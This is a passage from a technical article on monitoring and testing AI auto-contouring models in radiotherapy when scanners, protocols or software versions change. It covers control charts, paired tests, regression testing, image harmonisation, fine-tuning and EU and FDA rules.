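The same dilution occurs within a department that runs two scanners. If a new scanner takes half the patients and worsens an organ's scores by one standard deviation, 67% of the scores on a combined chart are worse than the old median. The combined chart then takes about 108 contours to raise an alarm. A chart for the new scanner alone needs 24, which the department collects after scanning about 47 patients across both scanners.

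The separate chart has to keep the old scanner's centre line. If the program recalculates it from the new scanner's scores, the loss becomes part of the baseline and the chart no longer shows it. A new model, however, needs a new baseline. In Beijing, an update raised the average DSC between automatic and approved organ contours from 0.88 to 0.95, so the old limits would have been too loose for the new version. When a department changes both scanner and model, as in Eindhoven, it can compare the new model's scores on the two scanners over the same weeks.

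Splitting results by scan protocol can help show where automatic contouring fails. In the Aarhus study *In-depth analysis of failure rates and -modes in auto-segmentation of the esophagus* (Thorsen, Knap and colleagues, 2026), a model developed on scans with contrast agent contoured the oesophagus in 402 lung cancer patients. Reviewers confirmed 53 failures, with significantly more on scans without contrast. They found an obvious cause for every failure on contrast scans but for only 52% of those without, which is consistent with unfamiliar images being part of the problem. However, the groups also differed in treatment, since most scans without contrast came from patients receiving a few high-dose sessions. Different tumours or editing habits could explain part of the gap.

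Differences between clinicians are another reason to split a chart. *Development of a Scalable and Maintainable QA Platform* (Palazzo, Paganelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard built in Milan that plots each clinician's corrections separately. Corrections for 66 prostate cancer patients showed no trend over time but differed clearly between clinicians, mainly for the femoral heads. If one clinician plans most of the patients from a new scanner, that clinician's habits will look like a scanner effect.

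Control limits can also depend on treatment technique. *Automated contouring and statistical process control for plan quality* monitored the dose inside automatic contours in a breast cancer trial and needed separate limits for two techniques because the dose varied less with one than with the other.

A department can't keep a separate chart for every combination of scanner, protocol and clinician, because each chart would have too little data. Two scanners, three protocols and seven oncologists would require 42 charts, and 67 humerus contours in six months would average fewer than two per chart. A more practical approach is to store the scanner, protocol and clinician with every score, keep permanent separate charts only for each scanner, and use the other labels to investigate alarms. Van Acht and colleagues' system now records the treatment protocol in the file names.

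## Testing and correcting a model when the scanner or protocol changes

A control chart can reveal a problem only after clinicians have corrected contours on the new images. But departments plan most changes of scanner, protocol and software well ahead, so they have time to test the contouring model before a change affects any patient.

### A paired test before the first patient

The most sensitive test uses the same method as the experiments that change one setting at a time. Staff save the raw data from a set of recent local patients, reconstruct each scan with the old and the new settings, and run the model on both versions. An expert outlines the organs by hand without seeing the model's output, because a reference contour made by correcting that output would favour the model. Scanners usually keep raw data for only a short time, so staff have to start saving it well before the change.

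The department keeps this set of patients and reuses it after every later change. The set should include some difficult cases, such as patients with metal implants, prostate spacers or unusual anatomy, because tests on typical patients can't show how the model fails on difficult ones.

Staff also have to decide beforehand how much change to accept for each organ. One DSC limit doesn't work for all organs because the same error lowers the DSC more for small organs. By the rule for spheres, an error of 0.5 mm all round lowers it by about 0.2 for a lens, 0.04 for a parotid gland and 0.01 for the liver. A limit in millimetres is easier to apply, and it can be tighter for organs such as the spinal cord, where the highest dose at any point matters. Departments have to choose these limits themselves because there is no consensus on thresholds for individual organs, as Barati, Duan and colleagues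 (2026) point out in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*.

The paired test covers a new kernel, slice thickness or reconstruction method. It doesn't fully cover a new scanner, because the new machine generally can't reconstruct the old one's raw data, and scanning patients twice would give them extra radiation. So for a new scanner, the department has to compare separate groups of patients and check the first contours more closely than usual.

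### How many patients the test needs

Suppose the department wants to show that an organ's average DSC has changed by less than $\Delta$. Let $\sigma_d$ be the standard deviation of the change between patients. If there is truly no average change, the test has an 80% chance of succeeding with about

$$n = 8.6\left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

patients. With $\sigma_d$ and $\Delta$ both at 0.02, that is nine patients, or eleven after allowing for the uncertainty of estimating $\sigma_d$ from so few. In the earlier example, a comparison of separate groups needed 107 patients per scanner for the same limit.

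Eleven patients are far too few to find a rare failure. If a change makes the model fail in a share $p$ of patients, the chance that at least one of $n$ test patients shows the failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of patients affected | Chance of seeing it in 20 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 4% | 56% | 74 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

A department can compare the model's old and new outlines on 75 or 100 patients because this comparison requires no reference contours. Experts can't draw reference contours for hundreds of patients, but they can do so for a smaller set.

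### Why a software update needs the same test

Commissioning measures how well one version of a model works on one kind of image, so the results may no longer apply after a new scanner changes the images or an update changes the model.

Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, developed a two-step test for software updates at a hospital in Tokyo. They ran three versions of Siemens' AI-Rad Companion (VA30, VA50 and VA60) on the scans of 109 patients and first compared each version's outlines with the previous version's. They flagged an organ if the average DSC between versions was below 0.99, the mean distance between the outlines was above 0.5 mm, or the largest distance was above 2 mm. They then compared the outlines of the flagged organs with oncologists' contours.

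This reduced the work from 28 organs to nine. Most of the nine had hardly changed. The lenses and optic nerves, for example, were one slice longer. Three organs differed significantly in their agreement with the oncologists:

| Organ | Update | Average largest distance from the oncologist's contour | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | VA30 to VA50 | 29.4 → 13.7 mm | Outline no longer included the brainstem |
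| Rectum | VA30 to VA50 | 7.6 → 11.3 mm | Outline too short in nine of 25 patients, stray piece in one |
| Bladder | VA50 to VA60 | 7.0 → 5.4 mm | Better border with the prostate in most patients |

The rectum's average DSC was 0.85 both before and after the update, so a test based on DSC against expert contours would have missed the problem. One patient's contour included a stray piece up to 57 mm from the true rectum, and that patient accounts for about half of the rise in the average distance. A failure this rare has only a 64% chance of appearing in a set of 25 patients. According to Tomita and colleagues, the vendor's documentation didn't mention the loss of quality.

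The strict DSC limit makes it fairly safe to skip the organs that pass. If the old outline has a DSC of 0.85 with the expert's and 0.99 with the new outline, then by the Jaccard bound the new outline's DSC with the expert's is between 0.84 and 0.86. Looser limits (0.9, 2 mm and 10 mm) would have flagged the brain and rectum but missed the bladder. Even with the strict limits, staff can miss one bad case if they check only averages, since 24 identical outlines and one with a DSC of 0.80 still average 0.992. Staff should therefore also check the worst case for each organ. The same two steps work for a protocol change, comparing two reconstructions instead of two software versions.

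When MD Anderson upgraded RayStation from version 11B to 2024A in 2025, Barati and colleagues ran a regression test, which repeats an earlier test after a change to check that nothing has got worse. They reran the contouring model on 75 patients from its original commissioning. Results for the head and neck, chest and male pelvis were broadly stable, but in one chest patient the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. The breast model, which had failed commissioning in the old version, failed again, in one case outlining a shoulder as the breast.

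Barati and colleagues list eight structures whose models the maker had updated, but results also changed for structures not on the list, including the mandible and the left lung. The mandible's HD95 fell from 11.1 to 9.4 mm, while the left lung got slightly worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because an unchanged network normally draws the same outline on the same scan. The list may be incomplete, since the researchers also describe the mandible's improvement as consistent with the maker's release notes. Testing every organ is therefore safer than relying on such a list.

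The oesophagus results show why the test should include dose. The organ's DSC in the chest patients rose from 0.77 to 0.79. In a typical patient, the average dose inside the new outline differed from that inside the clinical contour by about 1% of the prescribed dose, but in a few patients it differed by up to 46%, because the model's outline stopped short. (One of the researchers works for RaySearch, which makes the software.)

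Reusing old scans isolates the effect of the software, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only on images from a newer scanner. The humerus failure in Eindhoven, which came from a new model version in combination with a new scanner, was a fault of this kind. When both change, the department needs to test all four combinations. In this invented example, each change is harmless by itself:

| Average DSC | Old images | New images |
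|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| New model | 0.95 | 0.70 |

### Degrading a clinic's own scans

All of these tests need images made with the new settings. Highton and colleagues designed a test that a clinic can run without such images, using only its own scans and expert contours. Their test treats the model as a black box, so it also suits commercial products whose design and training data are secret.

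The software first removes the noise from a scan and converts each voxel's HU back into an attenuation coefficient. It then simulates the X-ray measurements that such a body would produce. If $Q_0$ photons set out along a path with total attenuation $S$, about

$$Q_0\,e^{-S}$$

reach the detector, and the simulation varies this number at random as a real scanner would. The software adjusts $Q_0$ and two other values until the noise has the same texture as in the clinic's own scans. Lowering $Q_0$ further imitates a lower dose. Other versions of the test insert a steel rod into the spine or tilt part of the body, as if the patient had moved during the scan. Finally, the software reconstructs the image and runs the model on it.

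The result is a weighted average of the loss at each severity $s$:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\sum_s \omega_s\,(\mathrm{DSC}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{DSC}_s)}{\sum_s \omega_s}.$$

For noise, the weights $\omega_s$ reflect how often each level occurs in real scans. Based on a public collection of lung scans, noise of 10 HU received about five times the weight of noise of 20 HU, and levels of 100 HU or more received none. This keeps extreme images that a clinic would never see from dominating the score.

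Highton and colleagues tested research models on 30 liver scans and 30 scans with lung nodules. The ranking of models can depend on the test. The narrow brightness window described earlier gave the plain U-Net a clear lead on clean liver scans, but after the weighted loss from noise was included, the versions with and without the window both had a DSC of about 0.69. The ranking also depended on the task. With metal streaks, nnU-Net's DSC fell less than the plain U-Net's on the liver (0.07 compared with 0.11), but both fell by 0.17 on lung nodules. Simulated movement hardly affected the liver contours.

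Simulated movement misleadingly improved some outlines when it left a break in the image right at the edge of a nodule, because the break marked that edge for the model. Highton and colleagues therefore recommend placing artefacts at random.

The simulation always uses filtered back-projection with one standard filter, so it can't show how a model will perform with a particular new kernel or a deep-learning reconstruction. It is better suited to comparing products before purchase, or checking the effect of a planned cut in dose, than to approving a new scanner. Five of the six researchers work for or founded Aival, a company that tests medical AI.

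### Changing the images

If a test shows a loss of accuracy, the department can keep the old settings. If it wants the new ones for other reasons, it can keep the old reconstruction solely for contouring, so that the scanner produces two sets of images from the same raw data. The model outlines the organs on the old-style images, and staff copy the outlines to the new ones, where the patient is in exactly the same position. The extra images take up little storage, about 100 MB for 200 slices. The larger drawbacks are an extra step for every patient and the risk that someone plans a treatment on the wrong images. Keeping the old reconstruction can't undo a change in what the scanner measured, such as a different tube voltage, and it may stop working when the department changes manufacturer.

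Harmonisation alters the finished images to resemble the old ones. To match sharpness, a filter can multiply the image's content at each level of detail $f$ by

$$H(f)=\frac{M_{\text{old}}(f)}{M_{\text{new}}(f)},$$

where $M$ is the share of an object's contrast that each kernel preserves at that level. If the old kernel preserved 20% and the new one preserves 50%, $H$ is 0.4 and the filter smooths the image. In the opposite case $H$ is 2.5, and the filter makes the noise at that level 2.5 times as strong too. It is therefore much easier to soften a sharp image than to sharpen a soft one.

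A neural network can learn more complicated conversions, but it may also erase a faint border or add a false one, so the department has to test it as carefully as the contouring model. Making an image more like the training images doesn't guarantee a better contour. In the phantom experiment on dual-energy CT, the contouring network did best on a reconstruction that wasn't in its training data.

### Changing the model

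Training on more varied scans makes a model less dependent on one scanner, and TotalSegmentator's steadier volumes across contrast phases suggest this works. It requires many scans with good contours, and for most commercial products only the manufacturer can do it. Adding artificial variation to existing scans (augmentation) is easier, but the results are mixed. In experiments by Highton and colleagues, augmentation raised the plain U-Net's DSC on clean liver scans from 0.81 to 0.86 but lowered it on lung nodules from 0.75 to 0.70.

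Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on local patients. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned RT-Mind-AI, which its maker had trained on 122 patients from one institution. They used the approved contours of 60 local patients with rectal cancer, all scanned on the old Siemens scanner. Training made 60 passes through these scans on a single graphics card. The learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step, started low and fell by 10% with every pass, so the later passes changed the network very little. They then tested the fine-tuned model on 30 new patients from the Siemens scanner and 30 from the new Philips scanner.

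| DSC, before → after fine-tuning | Siemens | Philips |
|---|---|---|
| Small intestine | 0.838 → 0.853 | 0.806 → 0.834 |
| Bladder | 0.967 → 0.961 | 0.964 → 0.961 |
| Femoral heads | 0.956 → 0.949 | 0.972 → 0.970 |

Fine-tuning improved contours of the treatment target the most, raising DSC by 11% to 0.88 on Siemens scans and by 9% to 0.87 on Philips scans. The original model had drawn the target too large. After fine-tuning, the outlines were only 1 to 3% too small on average.

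These gains came mainly from learning the hospital's contouring practice. The model was fine-tuned without Philips images, and the target contours improved about as much on the scanner the hospital already had. The gap between the scanners hardly narrowed; for the small intestine, HD95 was 3.3 mm worse on Philips scans before fine-tuning and 2.7 mm worse afterwards. Fine-tuning on images from the new scanner might help more, but a department with five suitable patients a week would need 12 weeks to collect images from 60. The bladder contours also became very slightly worse, so staff have to retest every organ, not just those they hoped to improve.

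Chen and colleagues trained new networks at MD Anderson with a vendor's toolkit, using data from only 30 to 39 local patients for each body region. Training took about three to six hours per network. Agreement with the hospital's approved contours improved significantly for 14 of 24 structures, but for only two of the 12 in the head and neck.

A locally trained model can also reproduce contouring practices that the department has given up. The vendor's breast outline left out the chest muscle and stopped short of the skin, which suits modern rotating-beam treatment. The locally trained model included the muscle and skin, as the hospital had done for an older technique. Its higher score against the approved contours therefore doesn't prove that its outlines were better for current treatments.

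### What guidance and law require

In 2024, Hurkmans and colleagues published a joint guideline from ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) on developing, validating and reporting AI models in radiotherapy. It covers quality assurance, updates and upgrades, but it is professional advice, not law. Barati and colleagues cite it but concluded in September 2026 that there is no consensus procedure for commissioning and routine checks. Tomita and colleagues cite a US working group that recommends reassessing contours after an update, but found no detailed method in existing guidelines.

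In the European Union, contouring tools must comply with the medical device regulation. De Biase and colleagues write that the vendor is responsible for compliance when the product is commercial, and the hospital is when it develops the software itself. They add that these responsibilities are hard to separate when a hospital trains a vendor's network on data from its own patients, so a department should settle who is responsible before it fine-tunes a model.

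The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside assessment. Makers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell the maker about risks. These duties did not yet bind makers or users of contouring software in late 2026. The original Act applied them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

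In the United States, a maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they could have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application. The agency's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

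GE HealthCare's contouring product, MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, has such a plan. The FDA (2026) cleared the product in a letter dated 27 March, and GE HealthCare (2026) announced the clearance on 4 June. The plan covers new CT and MRI models, retraining with better data, and applying existing CT models to images from one type of cone-beam scanner. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application.

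The maker has to test each new or retrained model with DSC and a distance measure. If an earlier release outlined the same organ, the maker must also show that the new model is no worse than the latest release, within a set margin. Small losses could add up under this rule. If the margin were 0.02 in DSC, four releases in a row could lose up to 0.08 in total without failing a test. A hospital can check for this by using its own test set to compare each release with the version it first commissioned. It also has to test the models on images from its own scanner, because the maker evaluated the models in this clearance on 189 images from seven institutions, which may not cover the hospital's new scanner or kernel.
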